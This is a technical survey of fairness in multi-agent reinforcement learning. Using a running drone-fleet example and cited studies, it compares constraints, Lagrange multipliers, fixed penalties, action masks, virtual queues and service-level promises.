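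The method judges each policy by the largest gap in returns that is plausible given the uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose the largest permitted gap is 0.10 and the estimated returns for two groups are 0.60 and 0.55, each uncertain by 0.04. The gap could be as large as 0.64 − 0.51 = 0.13, so the program rejects the policy. Once more data has reduced the uncertainty to 0.02, the largest plausible gap is 0.09 and the policy becomes acceptable. When there is too little data to approve other policies, the agents follow a starting policy that the designer already knows to be fair.

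Song and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no training episode exceeds the limit, where the designer chooses δ. The proof covers problems small enough to list every state in a table. They tested the method on a chain of seven states with two tasks. An earlier algorithm that constrained only the first task produced large gaps on the second, although the tasks were similar. A designer who wants fair on-time rates and fair waiting times should therefore constrain both.

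For larger problems, Song and colleagues use neural networks, without the guarantee. In six experiments, the largest gap was 17% to 58% smaller than with the earlier algorithm, even after they had modified that algorithm to alternate between tasks. The "groups" were simulated robots with different bodies or physical conditions, such as an ant and a humanoid, each with its own policy. The experiments didn't include the conflict that arises in a fleet, where classes compete for the same drones and serving one class better can mean serving another worse.

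### Rules that apply to every decision

A designer can avoid multipliers by restricting which actions agents may take, most simply with a mask. A policy network gives each action a score, which the program converts into a probability. The mask sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the others before the agent chooses. The rule then holds from the start of training, as long as the agent has the information to apply it and at least one action is still allowed.

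A hard rule that looks like minimal protection for one class of tasks can give that class complete priority. Under the earlier rule, no drone may start an A task while any B task has waited longer than two days. If unserved tasks stay in the queue, 40 B tasks pass the two-day mark each day, and the fleet has to serve all of them before it starts on class A. That leaves capacity for 20 of the day's 60 new A tasks, so the total falls to 100 points and the backlog of A tasks grows by 40 a day.

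A quota is more predictable. Reserving 10 of the fleet's 60 daily visits for class B gives that class a service rate of 25% when 40 B tasks arrive. If only five arrive, five visits go unused unless class A can use them.

Quotas control how much effort a class of tasks receives, which may not match the service those tasks get. *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling* (Sharma and Meshram, 2026) shows this in a simulated charging station for electric cars. Class B made up 30% of arrivals, and the quota reserved 30% of the chargers for it. But class B cars needed an average of 9.5 time slots of charging and class A cars only four, so class B accounted for about half of the total work, and its quota was too small for that workload.

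### Keeping a running debt to each class

Sharma and Meshram's alternative to the quota is a virtual queue, a counter that records how much service the fleet owes each class. Li, Liu and Ji (2019), in *Combinatorial Sleeping Bandits with Fairness Constraints*, analysed such counters in a simpler setting, where a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Their fairness requirement is that the program choose each option i in at least a fraction rᵢ of rounds. The options could be workers, advertisements or clients of a wireless network, so whether this is workload or service fairness depends on the application. The debt changes as follows:

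Qᵢ(t) = max(0, Qᵢ(t−1) + rᵢ − dᵢ(t−1)),

where dᵢ is 1 if the program chose the option in that round and 0 otherwise. In each round, the program picks the available options with the highest values of

Qᵢ + η × (estimated value of option i).

The parameter η sets how much value counts relative to debt. In the running example, suppose each of the 60 daily visits is a round and class B must get one visit in six. The debt to class B rises by 1/6 per visit, and B comes first once the debt exceeds η × (3 − 1). That takes 120 visits, or two days, with η = 10, and 20 days with η = 100. Class B then gets about one visit in six, but the fleet never makes up the 200 visits it owes by then, which count for less and less in the long-run average.

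Li and colleagues prove that the method meets any set of requirements that could all be slightly stricter and still be achievable. They also prove that its average loss of reward, compared with the best policy that satisfies the requirements, is at most N/(2η) plus a term that shrinks as learning proceeds, where N is the number of options. A high η therefore brings more reward in the long run but takes longer to meet the requirements. In a simulation with three options, a learning algorithm without debts chose the first option 40% of the time instead of the required 50%. With debts, every setting of η met the requirements by round 20,000, but with η = 1,000 the first option stayed below 50% for roughly the first 10,000 rounds.

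A virtual queue is close to a multiplier that the fleet keeps adjusting during operation. Li and colleagues note that their approach reduces to a standard multiplier method when nothing is random. The queue influences every decision, but it guarantees only a long-run average.

Sharma and Meshram apply the idea to service fairness at a charging station with fewer chargers than cars. Each car needs a certain amount of charging before its owner leaves. The standard solution is to serve the cars with the highest Whittle index, a score for how much is gained by serving a car now. In their main simulation, class A cars needed two to six slots and had plenty of time, while class B cars needed six to 13 and had little time to spare.

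The published formula may explain why this index disadvantages class B. A car with time to spare scores 0.8. A car that needs charging in every remaining slot scores 0.8 + 1.5 × 0.99^(T−1), where T is the number of slots left. This is 2.29 for a car with two slots left and 2.14 for one with 12, so a short job about to miss its deadline goes ahead of a long one. If the long job misses one slot, it can no longer finish on time. The index also gives high scores to cars that can't finish, because even partial charging reduces the penalty for unmet demand.

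Sharma and Meshram add a class's debt to the index of every car in that class that can still finish. The debt grows when the class's completion rate is below its floor, which is 50% for class B. In a simulation of 5,000 time slots with five to 30 chargers, this gave class B a consistently higher completion rate than the quota did. In a second simulation, where class B cars were less profitable, the loss of profit was largest with 20 to 25 chargers and close to zero with 50.

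Their opening illustration of the standard index's bias is less convincing because no scheduler could complete any of its class B jobs, which need at least seven slots of work but have deadlines of at most five. The later simulations don't have this flaw.

### One large job among many small ones

Some rules limit the delay of each job rather than the average delay for a class of jobs. *Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one for servers that run language models. Each job is an AI agent that makes several calls to a model, for instance to summarise parts of a long document. Serving the shortest job first gives a good average completion time, but a large job can wait indefinitely if small ones keep arriving.

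Justitia orders jobs by when they would finish if the server divided its capacity equally among all active jobs. It keeps a counter V of how much service each job would have received that way. The counter rises at a rate of M/N, where M is the server's memory capacity and N is the number of jobs that would be active under equal sharing. A job that arrives when the counter is at V and needs C units of service gets the number V + C, and Justitia runs the job with the lowest number first.

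Suppose a job that needs 100 units arrives when V is 0, so its number is 100. A five-unit job that arrives when V is 20 gets the number 25 and goes ahead. Once V passes 95, every new five-unit job gets a number above 100 and waits behind the large one. Since numbers never change after arrival, later small jobs can't delay the large job indefinitely.

Yang and colleagues prove that a job finishes at most

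2c_max + C_max/M

later than it would under equal sharing, where c_max is the cost of the largest single model call and C_max is the cost of the largest job. The limit doesn't depend on how many small jobs arrive. It isn't a limit on the total wait, however, because equal sharing is itself slow when many jobs are active. The proof also assumes that the scheduler knows each job's cost, whereas the real system predicts it with an average error of 53%.

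In a test with 300 jobs, average completion time was 57.5% lower under Justitia than under VTC, an existing scheduler that tries to share capacity equally at every moment. 92% of jobs finished no later than they did under VTC, and the worst-affected job took 26% longer. Yang and colleagues also submitted one large job followed by a new small job every second. Under a shortest-first rule, the large job's completion time kept growing with the number of small jobs, but it levelled off under Justitia.

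### Promises that a city makes

Public institutions already set constraints of this kind for human workers. Liu and Garg study service level agreements, in which a city promises to respond to a given type of problem within z days with at least a stated probability β:

P(response time ≤ z) ≥ β.

San Francisco and Philadelphia, for example, aim to repair 90% of potholes within three days. Residents can check such a promise without knowing how the city schedules its workers, and officials can defend it in public. It would be much harder to debate publicly whether λ should be 48 or 96. An explicit limit also lets people see what they give up for stricter fairness. *Equity by Design in Task Allocation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limited the gap between the total gains of groups of workers who bid for tasks, and found that looser limits lowered the cost of getting the work done.

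A published promise doesn't ensure the service, though. New York's parks department promises to respond to illegal tree damage within eight days and to hazards such as dangerous trees within 14. Liu and Garg found that many responses from 2019 to 2022 were late and that some requests never led to an inspection. The department generally inspected hazards sooner than illegal damage, although hazards had the later deadline. Its staff told Liu and Garg that the targets were too inaccurate to guide operations.

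Part of the difficulty is that every promise uses capacity. In Liu and Garg's simplified model, a sufficient condition for keeping a promise is

(inspections available per day − requests to inspect per day) × z ≥ −ln(1 − β).

For a 90% promise, the right-hand side is 2.3. An eight-day deadline then requires spare capacity of 0.29 inspections a day, and a four-day deadline requires 0.58. The city must divide its spare capacity among all types of problem and all boroughs, so a tighter promise to one leaves less for the others.

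Someone therefore has to decide which promises to make. Houston bases its targets on what departments have managed in the past, which makes them achievable but can preserve old inequalities. Liu and Garg instead used data on 75,076 inspection requests from 2019 to search for good ways to divide inspectors among boroughs and types of problem. They scored each policy on efficiency (the total burden of delays and missed inspections) and equity (the differences between boroughs for the same type of problem). A balanced policy reduced the efficiency loss by 19% and the equity loss by 55% compared with what the department had done. It also improved on the department's record for 2021 and 2022, which they had not used in the search.

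A city that sets a floor still has to decide how much efficiency to give up for equity, but it can decide openly before the work starts. Equity is an objective in Liu and Garg's search, and the city can then publish the response times its chosen policy achieves.

If the promise covers only the requests that inspectors eventually handle, the department can improve its record by discarding old requests. A city can prevent this by counting discarded requests as late. Liu and Garg's scores similarly count each request without an inspection as a delay of 100 days.

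## Can a reward achieve everything a constraint can?

A reward can match an average constraint, but often not by giving a fixed number of points per task. Suppose the fleet in the running example has to serve at least 50% of class B tasks. The best plan is then 40 A tasks and 20 B tasks a day, for 140 points. The designer wants a reward that leads the fleet to the same plan.

### Bonuses and penalties in the running example

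The simplest attempt is a bonus of m points for each B task, which makes the day's total

180 − 2b + mb.

The bonus acts like the multiplier in the last section, so the fleet serves no B tasks when the bonus is below 2 points and all 40 when it is above. At exactly 2 points, every plan from b = 0 to b = 40 earns 180, so the reward does not favor the plan with 20 B tasks over the plan with none.

A penalty on the absolute gap in service rates is just as abrupt. It has no effect until its weight k passes 48, and then it forces both rates to 60%. This allocation meets the floor but yields 132 points instead of 140.

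Squaring the gap works better. Once the penalty weight k exceeds 24, the best plan leaves a gap of 24/k. The desired plan has service rates of 67% and 50%, a gap of 1/6, so k = 144 produces it. At that weight, the day's first B task reduces the penalty by 11.75 points, the 20th by 2.25 and the 21st by 1.75. Each B task also loses the fleet 2 points of value, so the fleet stops at 20. Because the reduction depends on what the fleet has already served that day, the drones need a record of it.

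The weight of 144 is also right only for these task values. If A tasks became worth 4 points, the same weight would leave class B at 45%. A penalty on the shortfall below the floor is less sensitive:

k × max(0, 0.5 − x_B).

With a weight of k, each of the first 20 B tasks saves k/40 points and later ones save nothing, so any weight above 80 gives exactly 20 B tasks. If A tasks were worth 4 points, any weight above 120 would give the same result.

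| Addition to the reward | Weight that gives 20 B tasks | Result with other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus per B task | none (a tie at 2) | 0 below 2, 40 above |
| Penalty on the gap | none (a tie at 48) | 0 below 48, 24 above |
| Penalty on the squared gap | 144 | 0 up to 24, then a gradual rise towards 24 |
| Penalty on the shortfall below 50% | any above 80 | 0 below 80 |

### Why weighted sums miss the target

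The long-run total of an ordinary reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. For any such sum, there is a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state, that maximises it. The squared gap and the logarithmic welfare functions are curved functions of these frequencies, and a constraint limits the frequencies themselves. Problems of both kinds belong to a wider family called convex Markov decision processes. In general, no fixed reward on the original states and actions can express them.

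Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected total of a single reward can express every goal. Csaba Szepesvári's essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) considers whether this is true of constrained problems. Adding the constrained quantities to the reward and training on the sum can fail, even if the designer knows the right multipliers. Such training can always end in a deterministic policy, which is wrong if the constrained problem requires random choices. Szepesvári calls the belief that this method works the scalarization fallacy.

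The essay's example has two states. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.75 and on the right otherwise, and only its first step counts. On the right, it earns 1 point and adds 1 to a second total. On the left, it can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 point but subtracts 1 from the second total. If the second total must average at least zero, the agent can move at most a third of the time when it starts on the left. If it started there half of the time, it could always move. The best behaviour in one state therefore depends on how often the agent starts in the other, whereas without constraints a single policy can be best from every starting state.

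*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* has an example closer to a fleet's work. An agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base, where it can't stay for two steps in a row. Tossing a fair coin at every choice solves the problem, with a third of the time in each place. Now suppose the designer pays 1 point per step at the base and a fixed amount per step at each site:

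- If both sites pay less than 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the sites.
- If a site pays more than 1, the agent goes to the best-paid site and stays.
- If both pay exactly 1, every policy earns the same.

Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints of this kind. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues aim to specify the exact requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than simply accept or reject it.

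### Why a zero duality gap does not help

These examples seem to conflict with the proof by Paternain and colleagues that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap. With a floor of 20 B tasks, the Lagrangian in the running example is

L = 180 − 2b + λ(b − 20).

As in the last section, the lowest upper bound is at λ = 2. Here it is 140 points, exactly what the best constrained plan earns, so the gap is zero. But at that λ, L equals 140 for every b from 0 to 40. The right multiplier therefore gives the best achievable value and the number of points to assign to each B task, but it doesn't identify the plan.

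*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves in general that every optimal policy of the constrained problem also maximises the weighted reward at the best multiplier. Other policies may maximise it too, including ones that violate the constraint. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, any strategy breaks even on average, but only playing the same even mix is safe if the opponent adapts.

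Paternain and colleagues also point out that reward weights and constraint thresholds trace the same Pareto front, the set of outcomes where more value is possible only with less service. In the running example, the front is a straight line from 180 points with no B tasks to 100 points with 40. With a bonus of 2 per B task, every outcome on the line scores the same. With any other bonus, the best outcome is at one end. If the front were curved, a bonus could make an outcome in the middle the best. For example, if the nth B task of the day reduced value by n/10 points, a bonus of 2 would lead the fleet to serve 20 B tasks.

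The fronts of real fleets probably lie between these two cases. If there are finitely many states and actions, and one decision-maker sees the full state, the front is made of straight segments. When a weight has a single best outcome, that outcome is always a corner. A large fleet's front may have so many corners that one lies close to the target. The running example has only two, so it shows the problem at its worst.

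### When the target does not even tie

In the running example, the desired plan at least ties with the others at the right bonus, but in other problems it loses at every weight. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, gives a small mathematical example. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below some limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where cos x is 0.87. A designer who uses a fixed penalty minimises cos x + c sin x instead. For c below 1, the result is x = π/2, which breaks the limit. For c above 1, it is x = 0, where sin x is well below the limit but cos x has its worst possible value. At c = 1, the right answer still loses because its total is 1.37, while both ends have a total of 1.

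The theorem by Paternain and colleagues rules this out for a single decision-maker, because for any average of two extremes, some policy achieves it. As the last section explained, drones that toss separate coins may not be able to produce that average. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) notes that constrained problems with several agents can have a positive duality gap. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves that the gap is zero for cooperating agents with partial views. The proof requires a convex set of policies, which means the team can choose any mixture of two policies, for instance by tossing a shared coin.

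Designers may also avoid random choices because they are hard to justify to the people affected. If a designer allows only deterministic policies, the same difficulty can arise with a single agent. Szepesvári explains that even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

### Letting the price move during operation

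*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* avoids the tie by letting the multiplier vary. The multiplier becomes part of the state, and the agent trains with many different values of it. During operation, a program keeps adjusting the multiplier based on the service each class gets.

Suppose the multiplier in the running example starts at 1.9. At the end of each day, it rises by 0.01 for every B task short of 20 or falls by 0.01 for every B task over 20. On the first day the fleet serves no B tasks, so the multiplier rises to 2.1. The next day the fleet serves 40, and the multiplier returns to 1.9. The fleet averages 20 B tasks a day but never serves 20 on any one day. If the program instead updated the multiplier after every visit, class B would get about every third visit and be served every day.

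The paper proves that long-run service then meets every floor with probability 1. The average value is at most ηD²/2 below the best possible, where η is the step size and D is the largest possible distance from the floor. In the running example with daily updates, this bound is 0.01 × 20²/2 = 2 points a day. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every floor and that the service measured between updates is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run service.

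As long as the multiplier stays above zero, it is proportional to the accumulated shortfall, like the virtual queues in the last section, so the designer can't freeze it after training. A fleet with a frozen multiplier would serve either no B tasks or 40. In a test with four regions that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of an agent's time, all 100 runs met the requirements when the multiplier kept updating.

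An ordinary Lagrangian method can achieve the same averages if it keeps training during operation, but it has to relearn the policy whenever a change in the multiplier changes which policy is best. In the example with a base and two sites, the policy switched about 8,000 short runs after the multiplier passed the critical value, and the shortfall kept growing in the meantime.

As another remedy, Szepesvári suggests updating the multiplier quickly and the policy slowly. In a simulation with one state and two actions, this made the policy settle slowly, with some oscillation, on the required even mix. When the speeds were reversed, as in most published methods, the policy kept swinging between the extremes. Szepesvári had not seen a complete proof that the remedy works.

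*Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2024) extended the moving multiplier to teams. The robots patrol zones that outnumber them, and each zone must have at least one robot present for a set share of the time. This is a form of service fairness, with zones as task classes. Each robot chooses its actions based on its own state and the multipliers. To keep the multipliers up to date, neighbouring robots share information about which zones are occupied, and this information spreads through the network.

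Agorio and colleagues prove that the team meets every requirement in the long run if, among other conditions, the required shares add up to at most one less than the number of robots. So three robots could guarantee each of five zones 40% coverage, although they could provide 60% if travel took no time. The proof covers only meeting these requirements, not maximising a total value at the same time. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the same kind of rotation when communication links between agents vary at random.

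### The case for constraints over penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that designers of deep-learning systems should not replace a non-negotiable requirement with a fixed-weight penalty. Besides the mathematical problem, they say, the weights take a lot of work to tune. In one test, a classifier's average predicted probability for one category had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the Lagrangian method, 15 succeeded. The Lagrangian method was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15.

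In another test, the aim was to remove half of a neural network's parameters. Finding a suitable penalty weight took seven training runs, whereas a constrained method can reach the target in one. Updating the multipliers made each run about 5% longer in the first test and 2% longer in the second. Neither test involved teams of agents, where the multiplier updates also depend on noisy estimates of long-run service.

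Their argument about accountability applies to fairness. Lowering class B's promised 50% service rate is a visible decision. A designer who uses the squared-gap penalty could instead reduce its weight from 144 to 100, which would lower class B's service rate to 46% but look like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often the better choice for a preference with no clear threshold. They also accept that constrained training can oscillate, and that a model may satisfy a constraint in training but not in use. Most importantly, they don't object to penalizing the amount by which a system violates a requirement, as the penalty on class B's shortfall below 50% does. They regard such penalties as a legitimate way to solve constrained problems.

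### Penalties that contain the target

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a general argument for such penalties, stating that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if the penalty weight is at least the largest multiplier. In the running example, the multiplier for a floor on the service rate is 80, because raising the rate from 0 to 1 would take 40 B tasks at 2 points each. At a weight of exactly 80, though, all plans with 0 to 20 B tasks tie, so the weight must be strictly larger.

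The designer doesn't need to know the multiplier exactly. But choosing a huge weight to be safe can make training noisier and the resulting policy too cautious, as *CSPO* (2026) explains. For example, suppose chance affects how many B tasks the fleet completes, and the penalty applies to each day's shortfall. Planning one more B task loses 2 points but reduces the penalty by k/40 points on days when the fleet would otherwise fall short. The best plan then misses the floor on a fraction 80/k of days, which is half the days at k = 160 and 1% at k = 8,000. To miss it that rarely, the fleet has to aim well above 20 B tasks and give up more A tasks than a constraint on the average would require.

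Squaring the shortfall makes the penalty smoother, but the fleet then never quite reaches the floor. In the running example, the remaining shortfall is 40/k, so class B gets 40% at k = 400 and 49% at k = 4,000. *CSPO* notes that smooth penalties typically match the constraint exactly only as the weight goes to infinity.

*Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026), a statistics paper, defends moderate squared penalties when the multipliers are small. In the running example, the shortfall is half the multiplier divided by the penalty weight, so it would be small if the floor barely worsened the objective. But a fleet often neglects a class because serving it would worsen the objective substantially, and then the multiplier is large.

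### A fixed reward with a running debt

To match a long-run average, a penalty has to apply to the long-run shortfall instead of each day's. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, show how to do this with a reward that never changes, which is the best reply to the claim that only constraints can guarantee such averages. They add the accumulated shortfall z to the state and use the reward

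r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where z′ is the shortfall after the action. The function Φ is zero when the agent owes nothing. It grows with the square of a small debt and in a straight line for a large one. Reducing the debt therefore earns more when the debt is large, up to a maximum that keeps the reward bounded.

As with potential-based shaping in a run of fixed length, the additions cancel except for a final term, so the agent's total is the ordinary reward minus Φ(final debt). That term makes the agent reduce the debt. Suppose that each time the agent reduces the debt by one B task, it gains 0.04 points for each task owed, up to a maximum of 4 points. If it gives up 2 points each time, reducing the debt is worthwhile until the debt is down to 50 tasks. Over 100 days, class B would get 1,950 of the 2,000 tasks due to it, a service rate of 48.8%. Over 1,000 days, the rate would be 49.9%.

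Only the final debt counts, so a fleet that planned over the whole run could ignore class B for the first half and make up for it in the second. The algorithm Yu and colleagues use limits such delays because it plans over shorter stretches and counts the debt at the end of each one.

They prove that, with high probability, the total shortfall and the total loss of reward both grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps. A run 100 times as long can have ten times the total shortfall but a tenth of the average shortfall per step. The proof covers a single learner in a problem small enough to list every state, and the designer must know by how much some policy can exceed the floor. It does not provide a comparable guarantee for a fleet of drones with neural networks.

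### How different are the two approaches?

Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the special case of the Lagrangian method in which the multiplier's step size is zero. Both approaches therefore train the agents on a reward that includes a weighted fairness term. The designer sets the weight of a fixed bonus, while a constraint leaves the training method to search for it.

The approaches overlap further when the designer damps the Lagrange multiplier to stop it from oscillating. On the cosine example, the plain Lagrangian method fails to converge, but with enough damping it finds the right answer at every limit that Ramirez and colleagues tested. They note that this damping is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty on the violation. In the running example, a bonus of 2 points per B task leaves all plans tied, but adding even a small penalty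 on the squared distance from 20 B tasks breaks the tie in favor of the desired plan.

For average constraints, the training objective mainly needs to include the target and a record of progress towards it, and a reward can include both. The bigger difference is between any finite penalty and a hard rule. Agents can benefit from breaking a rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Even an infinite penalty protects a class only if the agents have learned to avoid incurring it, whereas a mask removes the forbidden action regardless of what they have learned.

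## What happened when both were tried on the same task?

*Generalized Nash Equilibrium-Seeking Fairness in Multiagent Healthcare Automation* (Ekpo, Argawal and colleagues, 2025) compares a fixed fairness penalty with an adaptive constraint on a simulated resuscitation. Like most head-to-head tests, this one concerns workload fairness. The simulation has only one patient, so the results show who does the work but not which classes of task go unserved.

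Three agents with different skills have up to 50 steps to place a board under the patient, give chest compressions, fetch a breathing mask and give rescue breaths. The team earns reward for medically useful progress. The fairness score is Jain's index of the number of useful tasks each agent completes. The score is 0.33 if one agent does everything.

Some teams trained with a fixed penalty from the FairSkillMARL study, applied to the Gini coefficient of the workloads. Others trained with a method that Ekpo and colleagues call Fair-GNE, which constrains the average of Jain's index using a Lagrange multiplier. The program adjusted the multiplier after every step, up to 20. Ekpo and colleagues averaged each result over three training runs.

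| Fairness method | Task success | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 0.33 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 95% | 0.33 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 50 | 96% | 0.33 |
| Constraint (Fair-GNE), threshold 0.85 | 86% | 0.89 |

The constraint spread the work far more evenly than the penalty did, but task success was 9 to 10 percentage points lower.

### Why did the constraint spread the work better?

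Late in training, the constrained teams' multiplier averaged 19, well below the fixed weight of 50, so they were not penalized more heavily for the same amount of unfairness.

The choice of fairness measure doesn't explain the result either. When three agents switch from one doing all the work to an equal split, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.67 to 0 and Jain's index rises from 0.33 to 1. Both change by two thirds, so the equal split was worth about 33 points per step under the fixed weight of 50 and 13 under the multiplier of 19. The first small transfer of work away from the lone worker also changes both measures by the same amount.

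Another possible explanation is the schedule, since a multiplier that starts low lets the agents learn the task before fairness matters much. But that period was probably short. If the multiplier started at zero and one agent did all the work, the multiplier would rise by about 0.005 per step and reach its cap after about 3,900 of the 700,000 training steps. It would take longer if the agents shared the work more evenly at first.

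The two methods also differ in how they penalize the agents. *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* subtracts the Gini penalty at every step, so a team can reduce its total penalty by finishing sooner, even if one agent does all the work. This would fit the results in the table, where the penalty raised task success from 83% to 95% or more and left the index at its minimum. This explanation assumes an episode ends when the task is done.

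The constrained teams instead receive the multiplier times the index minus the threshold. With a multiplier of 19, a team loses about 10 points per step if one agent does all the work and gains about 3 if the agents share it equally. Once the work is even, the fairness term gives the team no incentive to finish sooner.

The penalty baseline may also be faulty. The index was 0.33 in every run at weights of 0, 10 and 50, so the penalty appears to have had no effect on the quantity it was meant to change. In the study that introduced the penalty, teams trained with it had Gini coefficients of 0.32 to 0.42, well below the 0.67 that results when one agent does all the work. However, those teams rarely completed the task, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

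Testing a fixed weight of 19 on the same Jain-based term would largely show where the gain comes from. If it worked as well as the multiplier, the gain would come from how the agents are penalized for unfairness, not from adapting the penalty's weight.

### Did the constrained teams meet the constraint?

Ekpo and colleagues also tried looser thresholds and reported the share of episodes that met each one. The last column below gives the lowest mean index possible given that share, calculated by assuming that passing episodes only just reached the threshold and that one agent did all the tasks in each failing episode.

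| Threshold | Task success | Multiplier | Mean Jain's index | Episodes reported as meeting the threshold | Lowest possible mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 86% | 19.0 | 0.89 | 88% | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 91% | 12.4 | 0.44 | 95% | 0.73 |
| 0.65 | 92% | 6.0 | 0.52 | 99% | 0.65 |
| 0.55 | 92% | 5.4 | 0.64 | 100% | 0.55 |

The reported shares of episodes are inconsistent with the mean indices at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.65. The mean could not be 0.44 if 95% of episodes had an index of at least 0.75, or 0.52 if 99% had an index of at least 0.65.

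Ekpo and colleagues say the satisfaction rate measures how often teams meet the goal during training, so it may cover different episodes from the mean index. If so, the teams must have shared the work much more evenly in training than in the test. The satisfaction rates therefore can't show that the finished policies met the constraint.

The mean indices suggest that the threshold gave the designer little control. Loosening it from 0.75 to 0.55 raised the mean index from 0.44 to 0.64, when a designer would expect it to fall. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations or errors of 0.19 to 0.32 at the three looser thresholds. The agents probably shared the work fairly evenly in some runs, while one agent did nearly everything in others.

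An oscillating multiplier could produce such a mixture. Suppose a team has only two policies. If one agent works alone, the team earns 10 points with an index of 0.33, and if all three share the work, it earns 5 points with an index of 1. With a threshold of 0.75, working alone is better when the multiplier is below 7.5, and sharing is better above that. As with the floor for class B, the multiplier keeps crossing 7.5, so the final policy depends on when training stops.

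This example also contradicts a convergence result in the study. Ekpo and colleagues state that if there are finitely many policies, each update finds the best one, and some policy meets the constraint, then training settles on a policy that meets it. The example satisfies all three conditions, but training never settles.

The strictest threshold may have worked because the multiplier stayed too high to trigger a switch. The program updates the multiplier at every step using the index, which is low early in an episode even when the team shares the work. Suppose the agents complete one task each, at steps 10, 20 and 30. The index is 0.33 after the first task, 0.67 after the second and 1 after the third, which averages 0.75 over steps 10 to 49. That average is below a threshold of 0.85, so the multiplier would keep rising to its cap even though every episode ended with equal workloads. The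 constraint's best result may therefore come from a multiplier that had almost stopped adapting.

### Identical policies or a penalty for acting differently

A designer can also restrict the form of the policy instead of its results. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (Grupen, Selman and Lee, 2022) compares such a restriction with a soft penalty in a game where three pursuers chase one evader. The team earned 50 points for a capture and lost 0.1 for each step without one. Pursuers trained on this shared reward adopted fixed roles, with two herding the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures.

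Fairness here meant sharing the captures evenly among the pursuers. Grupen and colleagues measured it by mutual information, which is zero when knowing a pursuer's identity gives no information about its share of the reward.

Grupen and colleagues' restriction, Fair-E, gives all pursuers the same network weights, so two pursuers that swapped places would also swap actions. They prove that a pursuer's identity then has no effect on reward if the pursuers have equal abilities and interchangeable starting positions. The softer method, Fair-ER, lets each pursuer keep its own network but penalises it for choosing a different direction from its teammates. A weight sets the penalty's strength.

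How much fairness reduced the success rate depended on the pursuers' speed, which stood for skill. Fair-E spread captures evenly, but its success rate fell steeply once the pursuers' speed dropped below 90% of the evader's. With penalty weights between 0.1 and 0.5, Fair-ER kept its success rate up until their speed fell to about 70% of the evader's, though its captures were slightly less even. With a weight of 1, the team did worse than with Fair-E. The soft penalty therefore allowed useful compromises between fairness and success, but the designer had to find the right weight.

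Grupen and colleagues attribute Fair-E's losses to the lack of roles, which slow pursuers need to trap a faster evader. But pursuers with identical policies can still take different roles. If each pursuer knows its own position, all three can follow the rule that the nearest one makes the capture. The losses may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of learning such a rule.

The results for slow pursuers are also hard to interpret. Below a speed of 0.9, even the unrestricted team had a good fairness score. Grupen and colleagues attribute this to failure, since pursuers who all fail share the reward equally. But they also report that pursuers trained on the shared reward maintained their performance until speed fell to 0.5. If so, failure can't explain the good scores between 0.9 and 0.5, and it is unclear how much unfairness there was to remove.

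The equivalent for service fairness would be to hide each task's class from the policy. In the running example, drones that could not tell A tasks from B tasks would serve about 60% of each and collect 132 points. This works only if the classes look alike in every other respect. If B tasks were farther away, the drones could still neglect them by avoiding long trips.

### A reward derived from a written requirement

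Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *HypRL*, had designers write a requirement in formal logic and then turned it into a reward. The reward measures how close the agents are to meeting the requirement. For example, a requirement that two agents' totals differ by less than 10 gives

10 − |difference|.

When several requirements must hold together, HypRL uses the lowest of their scores. When a requirement must hold at all times, it uses the score at the worst moment. HypRL is a reward method because it has no multiplier, but its reward contains the target.

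The fairness test had two agents and one resource on a four-by-four grid. An agent gained one unit of energy for each step it spent at the resource. The written requirement was that both agents keep returning to the resource and that their energy levels always differ by less than 10. After 500 training episodes of 100 steps, each agent gained 40 to 45 units per episode, close to the ideal of 50, and the gap between them had almost disappeared.

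Hsu and colleagues compared HypRL with four hand-written rewards, which added a fixed bonus when either agent used the resource and subtracted a fixed penalty when the gap between the agents exceeded 10. The bonus and penalty were 2 and 1 in the first reward, 20 and 5 in the second, 10 and 5 in the third, and 5 and 5 in the fourth. The first reward led to nearly full use of the resource but a large gap. The others narrowed the gap but were still worse than HypRL at combining fairness with use.

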